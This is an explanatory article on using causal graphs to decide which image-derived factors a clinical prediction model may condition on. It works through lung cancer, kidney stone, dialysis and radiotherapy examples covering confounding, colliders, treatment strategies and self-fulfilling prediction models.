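# Using causal graphs to decide which image-derived factors a clinical prediction model may use

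## Background: image-based prediction and how to read a causal graph

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's chance of some outcome from data available at a stated moment. Diagnostic models estimate whether a disease is present, while prognostic models estimate whether an event will follow, as the FRAX tool does for fractures. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) say in the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting guideline for such models, that the models are mainly used to support clinical decisions, such as whether to order more tests or start a treatment.

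A statistician who builds a prediction model by regression starts from a list of inputs, such as age, disease stage and tumour diameter, and the fitted equation uses only those inputs. Many recent models start from a whole medical image instead. For example, Wang, Sharpnack and Lee (2025), in *Improving lung cancer diagnosis and survival prediction with deep learning*, trained neural networks on chest CT scans to predict both lung cancer and the risk of death. The early layers of such a network turn the scan into a list of numbers, called the representation, and the last layer is usually close to an ordinary regression on that list. Training adjusts the early layers until those numbers predict the outcome as well as possible, and nobody selects what the numbers stand for.

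Nodes in the graph may stand for any image-derived factor, meaning any property of the patient or the scan that can be read from the image, such as tumour size or scanner type, even if no one has named it. *Eliminating biasing signals in lung cancer images for prognosis predictions* (van Amsterdam, Verhoeff and colleagues, 2019) points out that a network uses every factor in the image that is statistically associated with the outcome, so predicting from the image amounts to conditioning on all of them. Conditioning on a factor means using it as a model input, splitting the patients into groups by it, or restricting the data by it. In a regression, one can at least see which factors the model conditions on, but Collins and colleagues note that with machine learning even the predictors sometimes remain unclear.

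This does little harm if the model only forecasts what happens under the care that patients already receive. It becomes a problem when doctors use the forecast to choose the care, because conditioning on some factors distorts the estimated effect of treatment. Such a model can fit past patients very well and still be wrong about what a different treatment would do. A causal graph helps identify these factors. It consists of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops, and is formally called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG.

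### A lung cancer patient and two treatments

A patient has advanced non-small-cell lung cancer. The doctors can give an immunotherapy drug, which helps the immune system attack the tumour, either alone or with chemotherapy. They have a CT scan from before treatment, and they want to know which option gives the patient a better chance of being alive in two years.

Doctors routinely choose between giving immunotherapy alone and adding chemotherapy. In *Early physiological phenotypes and survival outcomes in advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, Yan, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed 381 patients with this cancer at one Chinese hospital. Of these, 153 received the immunotherapy drug penpulimab alone and 228 received it with chemotherapy. Every patient had a CT scan in the month before treatment and another about 12 weeks after it began. The hospital had no fixed rule for choosing the treatment.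 A team of specialists weighed the tumour's features, the extent of the disease, and the patient's physical condition, other illnesses and preference, among other things. The two groups therefore differed before treatment, and a plain comparison of their survival would mix the effect of chemotherapy with the reasons for giving it.

A simple graph for this case has an arrow from treatment to survival, and these further variables:

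- Emphysema, lung damage that is visible on CT, has an arrow to treatment (the team hesitates to add chemotherapy when a patient has other illnesses) and an arrow to survival.
- Uneven density within the tumour has an arrow to survival only.
- Muscle loss between the two scans has an arrow coming from treatment and an arrow going to survival.
- General fitness, which doctors judge by eye and nobody records, has an arrow to treatment and an arrow to tumour size, because a fitter patient's immune system holds the tumour back.
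- Aggressiveness of the tumour, also unrecorded, has an arrow to tumour size and an arrow to survival.

Fitness, aggressiveness, tumour size and uneven density come from the graph that van Amsterdam and colleagues built for a simulation, and muscle loss comes from Yan and colleagues' patients. Emphysema represents the other illnesses that the team considered. For now, we assume that the scan shows each factor perfectly, and we leave aside where the image itself belongs in the graph.

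According to *How to use directed acyclic graphs* (Feeney, Hartwig and Davies, 2025), an arrow means that changing the variable at its tail would change the variable at its head for at least one person, but it does not show the size or shape of the effect. A missing arrow is a much stronger claim, since it rules out any direct effect. Several omissions in the graph above are doubtful. Doctors surely look at tumour size when they choose a treatment, and fitness surely affects survival by routes other than tumour size. Van Amsterdam and colleagues left such arrows out on purpose, to get the simplest graph that produces the problem they wanted to study.

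### Chains, forks and colliders

A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A path is open if it carries association between its two ends and blocked if it does not. Paths are built from three patterns, and the effect of conditioning on the middle variable depends on the pattern.

In a chain, such as chemotherapy → muscle loss → survival, the path is open, and conditioning on the middle variable blocks it. Comparing only patients who lost the same amount of muscle therefore leaves out any harm that chemotherapy did by wasting muscle.

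In a fork, such as treatment ← emphysema → survival, the path is also open. Patients with emphysema get chemotherapy less often and die sooner, so chemotherapy would be associated with longer survival in the data even if it had no effect. Conditioning on emphysema blocks this path.

A collider is a variable with two arrows pointing into it, such as tumour size in fitness → tumour size ← aggressiveness. The path between fitness and aggressiveness is blocked unless we condition on tumour size. The simulation by van Amsterdam and colleagues sets tumour size equal to aggressiveness minus fitness, plus a little noise. Among patients whose tumours have size 1, a patient with fitness 0 must therefore have aggressiveness of about 1, and a patient with fitness 1 must have aggressiveness of about 2. Fitter patients have more aggressive disease among tumours of equal size, even though fitness and aggressiveness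 are independent in the whole population. Conditioning on a descendant of the collider, meaning anything it causes directly or through other variables, also opens the path, though usually less. For example, a size measurement taken from a scan is a descendant of the true size.

Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, combined these patterns into a single test, d-separation. A set of factors W blocks a path if the path has at least one chain or fork whose middle variable is in W, or at least one collider where neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in W. If W blocks every path between two variables, then W d-separates them, and the graph implies that they are not associated among patients with the same values of W.

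### The backdoor criterion and the adjustment formula

The paths that matter for a treatment decision run between treatment and survival. Those whose arrows all point from treatment towards survival carry the effect of the treatment. A backdoor path starts with an arrow into treatment, and any association that it carries is spurious. One wants to block every backdoor path and leave the effect alone. Pearl's backdoor criterion states when a set of factors W achieves this:

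1. no factor in W is a descendant of the treatment, and
2. W blocks every path between treatment and outcome that has an arrow into the treatment.

A set that meets both conditions is an adjustment set. The lung cancer graph has two backdoor paths. One is treatment ← emphysema → survival, which is open unless we condition on emphysema. The other is treatment ← fitness → tumour size ← aggressiveness → survival, which is already blocked because tumour size is a collider. Emphysema alone is therefore an adjustment set, and so is emphysema with uneven density. Emphysema with muscle loss is not, because muscle loss is a descendant of treatment. Emphysema with tumour size is not an adjustment set either, because conditioning on tumour size opens the second path, and we can't block it again by conditioning on fitness or aggressiveness, since neither was recorded.

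A network trained on the first scan is in this position. Tumour size predicts survival, because aggressive tumours grow large and kill, so the network will learn to represent size along with emphysema and uneven density. It then conditions on the one factor it needs, but also on one that biases the result.

Adjusting for emphysema alone is justified only if the graph is right to omit certain arrows, which is doubtful. Fitness almost certainly affects survival directly. If it does, treatment ← fitness → survival is another open path, and no set of recorded factors in this graph blocks it completely.

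Given an adjustment set, Pearl's adjustment formula turns ordinary patient records into an estimate of what would happen if doctors gave everyone the same treatment:

E[Y | do(t)] = Σ_w E[Y | t, w] P(w)

Y is the outcome, here 1 for a patient alive after two years and 0 otherwise. E[ ] is an average, so E[Y] is the proportion alive. The treatment t is 1 for immunotherapy with chemotherapy and 0 for immunotherapy alone, and do(t) means that everyone gets treatment t by intervention, whatever doctors would otherwise have chosen. The value w is one possible value of the adjustment set, such as "emphysema present", and Σ_w is a sum over all such values. E[Y | t, w] is the average outcome among patients on record with value w who received treatment t. P(w) is the share of all patients, on either treatment, who have value w.

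The formula's last term, P(w), weights each group by its share of all patients. The raw average among patients who received t instead weights each group by its share of those patients, P(w | t), which reflects the doctors' choices.

Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, describes a case in which the two weightings give opposite answers. In 1986 Charig and colleagues compared open surgery for kidney stones with a newer keyhole operation. Open surgery succeeded more often for stones under 2 cm (93.1% against 86.7%) and for larger stones (73.0% against 68.8%), but the keyhole operation succeeded more often overall (82.6% against 78.0%). Doctors had used the keyhole operation mostly for small stones (270 of 350 cases, against 87 of 350 for open surgery), which were easier to treat. Stone size influenced both the choice of operation and its success, so the graph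 has a backdoor path through size. Small stones made up 51% of the 700 cases, so the formula puts open surgery ahead, with a success rate of 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 83.3%, against 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 77.9% for the keyhole operation.

That last figure is the average treatment effect (ATE), E[Y | do(1)] − E[Y | do(0)], which is the mean difference in outcome between treating everyone and treating no one. A doctor with one patient usually wants to predict the outcome for a patient with that patient's value w of W under a given treatment t. Pearl shows in *Causal inference in statistics* that, under the same condition that W is an adjustment set, the average outcome of past patients with the value w who received t equals the average that would result from giving t to everyone with that value.

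The formula needs three assumptions, which Bulbulia (2024) lists in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, and the graph covers only the first, through the backdoor criterion. Exchangeability requires that, among patients with the same w, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared under either option. Consistency requires that "the treatment" is one well-defined thing, so that a patient's recorded outcome is the outcome under that treatment. Positivity requires that each treatment has some chance of occurring at every value of w, since otherwise there are no patients to average over. This is hard even to check when w is a whole CT scan, because no two scans are alike.

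### The five roles

Epidemiologists name factors by where they stand in the graph relative to treatment and outcome.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, like emphysema in the lung cancer case. Confounders are likely wherever doctors look at scans before choosing a treatment. A 2026 review, *Real-World Imaging Data*, lists treatment decisions that depend on imaging findings among the main obstacles to drawing causal conclusions from routine scans.

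A mediator is a variable that treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Muscle loss between the two scans fits this description. Yan and colleagues found larger muscle declines with the combination than with immunotherapy alone, and they suggest that muscle loss may affect survival, which a prospective study would need to test.

A prognostic factor is a cause or marker of the outcome that does not influence which treatment the patient gets. Uneven density within the tumour is one if the team does not consider it when choosing treatment.

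An effect modifier is a factor whose value changes how much the treatment helps. Suppose some tumours have a dead core with a poor blood supply, and chemotherapy does not reach these tumours well. Adding chemotherapy would then help those patients less, so a dead core, which can show on CT, would be an effect modifier. Unlike the other four roles, this role has no position of its own in the graph. An effect modifier normally has an arrow to the outcome, but as Feeney and colleagues explain, a graph does not show whether an effect varies between individuals. A dead core also makes the tumour's density uneven, so a single feature can easily be both a prognostic factor and an effect modifier. The difference matters when choosing a treatment, because a feature that only marks a poor outlook under both options gives no reason to prefer either.

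A collider is a common effect of two variables, as tumour size is of fitness and aggressiveness.

These roles cannot be read off the data. D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett (2023) constructed four data sets to show this in *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem*. Each has an exposure, an outcome and one further factor, Z. In all four, the outcome rises by 1 for each unit of exposure, and the correlation between exposure and Z is 0.7. The data sets differ only in the mechanism that generated them.

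| What Z is | Estimated effect without Z | Estimated effect with Z | True total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common effect of exposure and outcome | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Confounder | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Mediator | 1 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Common effect of two unmeasured variables, one a cause of the exposure and the other a cause of the outcome | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

Conditioning on Z is right in only one of the four rows, the confounder. The correlation between Z and the outcome can't show which row applies, because it is about 0.8 both for the confounder and for the common effect of exposure and outcome. For this reason, Donati, Lillo-Araya and colleagues (2026), in *The role of causal reasoning and directed acyclic graphs in multivariable regression*, warn against software that picks regression inputs by statistical strength, which can bring in mediators and colliders. A neural network trained on images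 also selects by association, from a far larger pool of candidates.

Deciding this requires knowledge from outside the data, and the easiest kind to get is timing. When D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues replaced Z with a measurement taken before the exposure, conditioning on it gave the right answer for the first three mechanisms but still gave the wrong answer, 0.88, for the fourth. Tumour size has this fourth structure in the lung cancer graph, so using only the pre-treatment scan would keep muscle loss out of the model but let tumour size in.

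When a clinician is choosing between two treatments, the graph suggests a default rule for each role. Other clinical questions may need different rules.

| Role | Position in the graph | Example on CT | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | Common cause of treatment and outcome | Emphysema | Use |
| Prognostic factor | Cause or marker of outcome, no influence on treatment | Uneven tumour density | Use |
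| Effect modifier | None of its own; usually an arrow to outcome | Dead tumour core | Use |
| Mediator | Between treatment and outcome | Muscle loss after 12 weeks | Leave out |
| Collider | Common effect of two variables | Tumour size | Leave out |

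## What the prediction is for

The default rules for each role assume that a clinician is choosing between two treatments. Suppose instead that a palliative care team wants to know how long the lung cancer patient is likely to live, so that the family can make plans. Tumour size, which a model for choosing treatments should leave out, is now among the most useful inputs. Patients with large tumours tend to die earlier, and the family's plans will not change the treatment, so the family does not need to know why size predicts death. Muscle loss on the 12-week scan is also useful if the team makes its forecast after that scan. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) also uses palliative care as its example of a decision that people make because of a risk rather than to change it.

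A factor is safe if a model can condition on it without biasing the answer to the stated clinical question in the setting of use. Tumour size is safe for the family's question but not for the doctor's. The setting matters because a forecast that is right in the hospital that supplied the training data can be wrong in a hospital that treats similar patients differently.

### Three questions and their formulas

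Let x stand for the values of all the model's inputs, whether they come from the scan or from the patient's file. A clinician might want any of these quantities for a patient with inputs x:

- The outcome under usual care, E[Y | x]. This is the average outcome of patients with inputs x, given whatever treatments their doctors chose.
- The outcome under a named treatment, E[Y | do(t), x]. This is the average outcome if every patient with inputs x received treatment t, and it is what a prediction under intervention estimates.
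- The difference between two treatments, E[Y | do(1), x] − E[Y | do(0), x]. This is the average treatment effect among patients with inputs x, which statisticians call the conditional average treatment effect.

Patient records give the usual-care outcome directly, and one can split it by treatment:

E[Y | x] = Σ_t P(t | x) E[Y | t, x]

Here P(t | x) is the share of patients with inputs x who received treatment t. If x is an adjustment set, then E[Y | t, x] equals E[Y | do(t), x], and the usual-care outcome E[Y | x] is an average of the outcomes under each treatment, weighted by P(t | x). These weights reflect doctors' past habits. If those habits change, E[Y | x] changes too, even if the disease and the drugs stay the same.

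A usual-care forecast can safely use any factor known when the prediction is made, as long as doctors in the new setting treat patients as the doctors in the training data did. Emphysema shortens survival partly by damaging the lungs and partly because patients with it get chemotherapy less often. A usual-care forecast should include both effects.

When the model predicts the outcome under a named treatment, the default rules hold, so it needs to include emphysema and should leave out tumour size. Whether to leave out tumour size also depends on the data. In a randomised trial, only chance has an arrow into treatment, so including tumour size cannot open a backdoor path. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) say in *The risks of risk assessment* that purely predictive methods can estimate outcomes under a named treatment only with data from randomised trials.

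The same factors are safe for predicting the difference between treatments, but fewer of them matter, because a factor that adds the same amount to the risk under both treatments cancels out. The difference alone may not be enough for the patient, though. Two people with identical predictions can reasonably choose differently because one cares more about survival and the other about side effects, and to make that choice they need the predicted outcome under each treatment.

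### How prediction models handle treatment

For many published models, it is unclear which of these quantities they estimate. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) adapted a European guideline on drug trials to describe four strategies for defining what to predict when some patients start a treatment after the moment of prediction. They apply the strategies to predicting death within ten years for 2,045 Dutch patients who had just started dialysis. The treatment is a kidney transplant, which 749 of the patients later received. In the table, T is the time to death in years, V is the time to transplant, and x is the patient's age and type of dialysis. The estimates are for a 50-year-old who starts on haemodialysis.

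| Strategy | Formula | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | P(T ≤ 10 given x) | Death, with or without a transplant | 43% |
| Composite | P(min(T, V) ≤ 10 given x) | Death or transplant, whichever comes first | 95% |
| While untreated | P(T ≤ 10 and T < V given x) | Death before any transplant | 34% |
| Hypothetical | P(T ≤ 10 given x, with V set to infinity) | Death if nobody received a transplant | 59–62% |

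The strategy that ignores treatment predicts the outcome under usual care. The composite and while-untreated strategies redefine the event but still describe usual care, because their results depend on how quickly patients get transplants. Only the hypothetical strategy estimates the outcome under a named treatment, here never having a transplant. It relies on the assumptions of exchangeability, consistency and positivity. The other strategies require the new hospital to transplant kidneys at the same rate, and to the same kinds of patient, as Dutch hospitals did then.

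None of the four gives the difference between two treatments. Subtracting 43% from about 60% compares a world without transplants to one in which some patients got them, so it does not show how a transplant affects a patient who receives it. Estimating that effect would require a second hypothetical estimate, such as the risk if everyone had a transplant after a year.

van Geloven and colleagues say that only the hypothetical strategy can inform a decision to start the treatment. They also cite a review of 16 models of death on dialysis. Five of the models came from a method that implies the hypothetical strategy, but none of the five publications explained what this meant for the predicted risk. Another five did not report how they had dealt with transplants at all.

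### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that some patients have a sign on their scan that raises their risk of death without treatment from 20% to 60%. With treatment, the risk is 15% whether or not the sign is present. Doctors know about the sign and treat 90% of the patients who have it and nobody else. Chance determines which patients with the sign go untreated.

| | Sign present | Sign absent |
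|---|---|---|
| Share of patients treated | 90% | 0% |
| Risk under usual care | 19.5% | 20% |
| Risk without treatment | 60% | 20% |
| Risk with treatment | 15% | 15% |
| Reduction in risk from treatment | 45 points | 5 points |

The usual-care risk for patients with the sign is 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 60% = 19.5%. A model that predicts usual-care risk therefore ranks them as no riskier than untreated patients without the sign, and this forecast is accurate. Suppose a hospital adopts the model and treats only patients whose predicted risk is above 25%. Nobody qualifies for treatment, so deaths among every 1,000 patients with the sign rise from 195 to 600.

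The error came from using a prediction of outcomes under usual care to decide on treatment. The sign belonged in the model because it is a confounder, and the backdoor criterion requires conditioning on it. Choosing different image-derived factors would not have corrected the error.

This happened with a real model, though researchers noticed before it could do harm. In the 1990s a group built models to predict death from pneumonia, hoping to identify low-risk patients who could safely stay at home. As van Geloven and colleagues recount in *The risks of risk assessment*, the algorithm predicted low risk for patients with asthma. Those patients had done well because hospitals gave them intensive care, which they would not have received at home.

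Including treatment as an input and setting it to "no" usually fails to give the untreated risk with real records. It works in the invented example because doctors there act only on the sign. The PREDICT model, built from the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand, gives an 11% five-year risk of cardiovascular disease for a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication. Changing her entry to no medication lowers the predicted risk to 8%. The drug itself most likely doesn't cause this difference. People who take it have often had high blood pressure in the past, which raises their risk and which the model does not include. The model estimates E[Y | t, x], which differs from E[Y | do(t), x] because x is not an adjustment set.

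Training only on untreated patients, or only on treated ones, has the same flaw, because it also conditions on treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on ECMO, a heart-lung bypass machine used in intensive care. All 58 used only patients who had been on the machine, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide whether to start it.

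Methods for predicting the right quantity, the outcome under a hypothetical intervention, were slow to appear. In *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2021) searched the health literature up to the end of 2019 and found only 13 eligible papers. One was the lung cancer simulation with tumour size as a collider.

### Accurate models that do harm

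In the invented example, anyone who compared predictions with outcomes would notice the harm, because the model predicts a risk of 19.5% for patients with the sign and 60% of them die. But *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes models that do harm and still score well on the most common measure of accuracy.

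Their example is palliative radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. A hospital that has been treating all such patients wants to spare some of them the side effects, so it decides to give radiotherapy only to those likely to live longest. Its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grew before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients had the most to gain from it.

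The usual measure of accuracy here is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. In another invented example, half the patients have fast-growing tumours, and with radiotherapy 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive six months. Then 60% of survivors and 40% of those who died had slow-growing tumours, and the AUC is 0.6 × 0.6 + ½ × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.60. Without radiotherapy, survival in the fast group drops to 20%, while survival in the slow group stays at 60%. Slow-growing tumours now account for 75% of survivors and 33% of deaths, so the AUC rises to 0.71 even though fewer patients survive.

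van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. They prove when each happens, under these conditions:

- The feature, the treatment and the outcome each take two values, and both outcomes occur in both groups of patients.
- Before the model, doctors treated everyone or no one.
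- With the model, they treat patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, and this means treating one group but not the other.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

If the treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, the model is self-fulfilling, whatever its AUC was on the historical data. Deploying the model is harmful if it takes away a treatment that was helping a group, or adds one that hurts. So if a hospital has been giving everyone a treatment that helps everyone, and then uses the model to reserve it for patients with a good prognosis, it will always do harm, and the AUC will never fall as a result.

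The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose doctors start giving a preventive drug, which nobody received before, to patients with a high risk of a heart attack according to a model. If the drug works, the high-risk group has fewer heart attacks, its rate moves closer to that of the low-risk group, and the AUC falls. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might then withdraw it, even though using it had prevented heart attacks.

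Calibration is a better warning sign. A model is calibrated if, among patients for whom it predicts a 40% chance of the outcome, 40% have the outcome. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for the fast group but only 20% survive, so a hospital that checked calibration would notice the problem. But researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination, which the AUC measures.

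Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on historical data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every group of patients with the same features x, either the treatment did not change or the treatment has no effect. The model's prediction for a group is fixed, so if it matches the observed outcome rate both before and after deployment, the rate has not changed, and any change in how doctors treated that group had no effect on it. A model that improves treatment must therefore lose calibration. One can check whether patients did better or worse than predicted, but other changes in care over the same period could also explain the gap.

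Even this warning disappears if the hospital retrains the model on its new records, because it will then predict 20% for fast-growing tumours. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical case in which doctors do not offer ECMO to patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10%, including stem-cell transplant recipients. The recipients' survival may then get worse because they do not receive ECMO, and if the technology improves, nobody finds out that it could now help them.

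Coma prognosis is a more extreme case. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss patients whose doctors withdraw life support because they predict a poor outcome. The patient dies, and the prediction appears correct whether or not the patient would have recovered. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This slows the feedback, but it can't show what would have happened to these patients if treatment had continued.

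For most imaging models, the theorem does not establish which way the AUC will move. A network's score for a CT scan is continuous, and doctors seldom treat everyone or no one. At the hospital that Yan and colleagues studied, for example, both treatments were common. van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such cases to future work. The theorem's main lesson is that a good AUC after deployment is not evidence of safety. In simulations that kept the two-valued feature, van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful self-fulfilling models without extreme treatment effects, and in some of these the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

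*From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) had made the more general argument a year earlier. An outcome model predicts what will happen if doctors keep making the same decisions, but using it to individualise treatment is meant to change those decisions. Larger datasets and more flexible networks do not help with this, and neither does prospective validation, in which researchers test the predictions on new patients. The radiotherapy model would pass such a test whether doctors ignored it or followed it.

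A cluster randomised trial tests a model's value. Researchers randomly choose which clinicians get access to the model, then compare outcomes between the patients of clinicians with and without access. When such trials are too expensive, the same paper recommends prediction under intervention, because its effect on decisions is foreseeable.

Repeating a trial for every new version of a model is rarely feasible. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier trial to calculate upper and lower bounds on the effect of an updated model. The method assumes that a prediction does not influence the true answer. This is reasonable when a model diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray, because the prediction does not change whether the patient already has it. The assumption fails for survival, since a prediction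 can change the treatment and therefore whether the patient survives.

### Are non-causal models useful?

These arguments have led some researchers to doubt that ordinary prediction models are very useful. Krishnadas, Leighton and Jones (2025) concluded in *Precision psychiatry* that simple models which miss causal relationships "may be futile at best and actively harmful at worse". For example, if a model predicts that a patient has an 80% chance of gaining weight on an antipsychotic drug, the psychiatrist cannot tell from that figure whether to recommend exercise or a different drug.

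Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in a commentary also titled *Precision psychiatry*, called this conclusion overstated and misleading. They argue that prediction models have other uses, such as telling patients what to expect, selecting participants for trials and helping with the statistical analysis of those trials. A model can also identify people at high risk, who can then be offered an intervention known to work on average. Their example is OxMIV, a tool that estimates the one-year risk of violent offending among people with severe mental illness. A high score can prompt clinicians to treat substance misuse or see the patient more often. They agree that choosing between no treatment, treatment A and treatment B requires causal methods.

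Krishnadas and colleagues (2026) replied that this is triage and should not be presented as personalised treatment. Much of the advice given after a high score, such as eating well and exercising, would be the same if the risk were 20%. But they accept that non-causal models can help with triage if people are open about what the models do.

Seyedsalehi and colleagues are right about predicting the outcome under usual care. The palliative care team needs a good forecast, and a causal model would add nothing to it. Krishnadas and colleagues are right about predicting the outcome under a named treatment and the difference between treatments, as their critics concede. The remaining dispute is about offering extra treatment to people with a high usual-care risk, which uses their risk under usual care to judge how much the treatment would help them.

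Treating patients because their predicted risk is high sometimes works well. If a drug cuts everyone's risk by a quarter, it lowers one patient's risk from 40% to 30% and another's from 8% to 6%, so the higher-risk patient gains five times as much. It also helps if the treatment is added to usual care, because the risk under usual care is then the right starting point. Concluding that a low-risk patient can do without treatment is much more dangerous, as the asthma case shows.

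But risk and benefit do not always go together. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a rule that treats people whose untreated risk is above a threshold with a rule that treats people whose expected benefit is above a threshold. The two rules can select quite different people. In a study of an American programme that required some unemployed people to attend job services, the predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. With fast-growing tumours, the patients with the worst prognosis do gain most from treatment, but the hospital still went wrong because it used a poor prognosis as a reason to withhold treatment.

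According to Liu and colleagues, a forecast is enough for a decision if the decision does not affect the predicted event and its consequences are already known. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain. A drug, however, is meant to change the outcome, and the doctor usually doesn't know how much it will benefit a particular patient. A forecast can also be enough when an intervention works so well for nearly everyone that differences in benefit hardly matter.

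Asking the causal question does not guarantee a good answer. Seyedsalehi and colleagues note that there may be unknown confounders, and that predicted outcomes are hard to validate for treatments the patient never received. Krishnadas and colleagues go further, saying that routine psychiatric data typically violate the assumptions because they leave out factors such as the patient's insight into the illness and the clinician's preferences. A causal model built on those data could be badly biased, and a doctor might do better with the risk under usual care and the average treatment effect from a trial. Krishnadas and colleagues want estimates of individual benefit to draw on randomised trials, and expect those estimates to be approximate.

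## Where the image belongs in the graph

The lung cancer graph has nodes for emphysema, tumour size, uneven density and muscle loss, but none for the CT scan that shows them. So far we have assumed that the scan shows each factor perfectly. Real scans are imperfect, and doctors also use them when choosing a treatment, so the scan needs its own node, with arrows from the factors and an arrow to treatment.

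### The image as an effect and as a cause

The arrows into the image come from the patient's body and from the equipment. An aggressive tumour grows large and leaves a large patch on the scan. Van Amsterdam and colleagues separate the biological process, here the tumour's true size, from a noisy view of it, the size measured on the scan. Das and Tan (2026), in *From Signals to Causes*, write the same idea as an equation, X = f(D, A, U), where the image (X) depends on the state of the disease (D), how the hospital acquired the image (A), and random noise (U).

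The arrow out of the image goes to treatment. A radiologist reads the scan, and the team discusses the reading and chooses a treatment. If someone erased the tumour from the image before that discussion, the patient would probably get a different treatment and might die sooner. Erasing it after treatment was over would not affect the patient.

These arrows do not form a loop, because the events happen in order and the two scans are separate nodes. The tumour causes the first scan, the first scan influences treatment, treatment changes the body, and the body causes the second scan.

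### What the doctors acted on

Suppose the doctors hesitate to add chemotherapy because they see emphysema on the scan. The backdoor path is then treatment ← scan ← emphysema → survival. The scan is in the middle of a chain, so conditioning on what it shows blocks the path. This works even if the scan shows emphysema poorly, because the doctors based their decision on the same scan.

Now suppose the doctors learn about emphysema from a breathing test and ignore the scan. The path is treatment ← emphysema → survival, and the scan is only a descendant of emphysema. Conditioning on the scan therefore blocks the path only partly.

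In a hypothetical example, half the patients have emphysema. Two-year survival is 40% for patients with emphysema and 60% for those without it. Adding chemotherapy doesn't change any patient's survival. A sign of emphysema appears on the scans of 80% of patients who have it and 20% of patients who don't. Doctors add chemotherapy for 20% of the patients they believe to have emphysema and 80% of the rest.

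| | Doctors judge by the sign on the scan | Doctors judge by a perfect breathing test |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with chemotherapy | 53.6% | 56.0% |
| Survival without chemotherapy | 46.4% | 44.0% |
| Apparent benefit in the raw data | 7.2 points | 12.0 points |
| Apparent benefit among patients with the same scan result | 0 points | 8.8 points |

The 8.8 points arise because the scan misses some cases that the breathing test finds. Of the patients without the sign, 20% have emphysema. The doctors know which patients these are and mostly withhold chemotherapy from them. As a result, only 6% of the treated patients in this group have emphysema, against 50% of the untreated, and the treated patients do better.

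Jerzak, Johansson and Daoud (2023), in *Integrating Earth Observation Data into Causal Inference*, report that an image is an adjustment set if the confounder is a function of the image alone. They study satellite images and anti-poverty aid in Africa, but the argument also applies to patients. They add that it matters little in practice whether the image causes the confounder or the confounder causes the image, since the analyst adjusts for the image either way. The calculation is the same in both columns of the table, but it removes all of the bias in one and about a quarter of it in the other. The difference depends on whether the image contains everything the decision-maker used, which is easier to believe if the decision-maker was looking at that image. Even then, Jerzak and colleagues note, an analyst can adjust only for objects that the image is sharp enough to show.

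Cancer doctors usually choose treatment using both what a scan shows and other facts about the patient. In *Surgery or radiotherapy for early-stage cancer study (SORT) target trial protocol*, Kagenaar, Lugo-Palacios and colleagues (2025) plan to compare surgery with precisely targeted radiotherapy for early lung cancer in England. Patients with a tumour near the centre of the chest may not be eligible for the radiotherapy. Older patients and those with several long-term illnesses are less suitable for surgery, so they get radiotherapy more often. The national cancer registry has little detail on where the tumour lies, so Kagenaar and colleagues expect location to remain an unobserved confounder. A CT scan would show the tumour's location but would help much less with measuring the patient's general fitness.

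In *Individual treatment effect estimation in the presence of unobserved confounding using proxies*, van Amsterdam, Verhoeff and colleagues (2022) studied 504 Dutch patients with stage III lung cancer who had chemotherapy and radiotherapy either at the same time or one after the other. Giving both at once is harder on the body, so guidelines reserve it for fitter patients. The main difficulty was that the patients' fitness was not recorded.

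The study measured the effect as a hazard ratio, the death rate with simultaneous treatment divided by the death rate with sequential treatment. The raw ratio was 0.66, which looks like a large benefit. Adjusting for age, tumour type, stage, weight loss, kidney function and a standard score of daily functioning raised it to 0.81. A model that treated some of these records as noisy measurements of a patient's underlying fitness, which was not observed directly, gave 1.01, or no benefit. Randomised trials had found 0.84, though in younger and fitter patients. The uncertainty intervals around 0.81 and 1.01 both include the trial result, so the cohort is too small to show which method is right.

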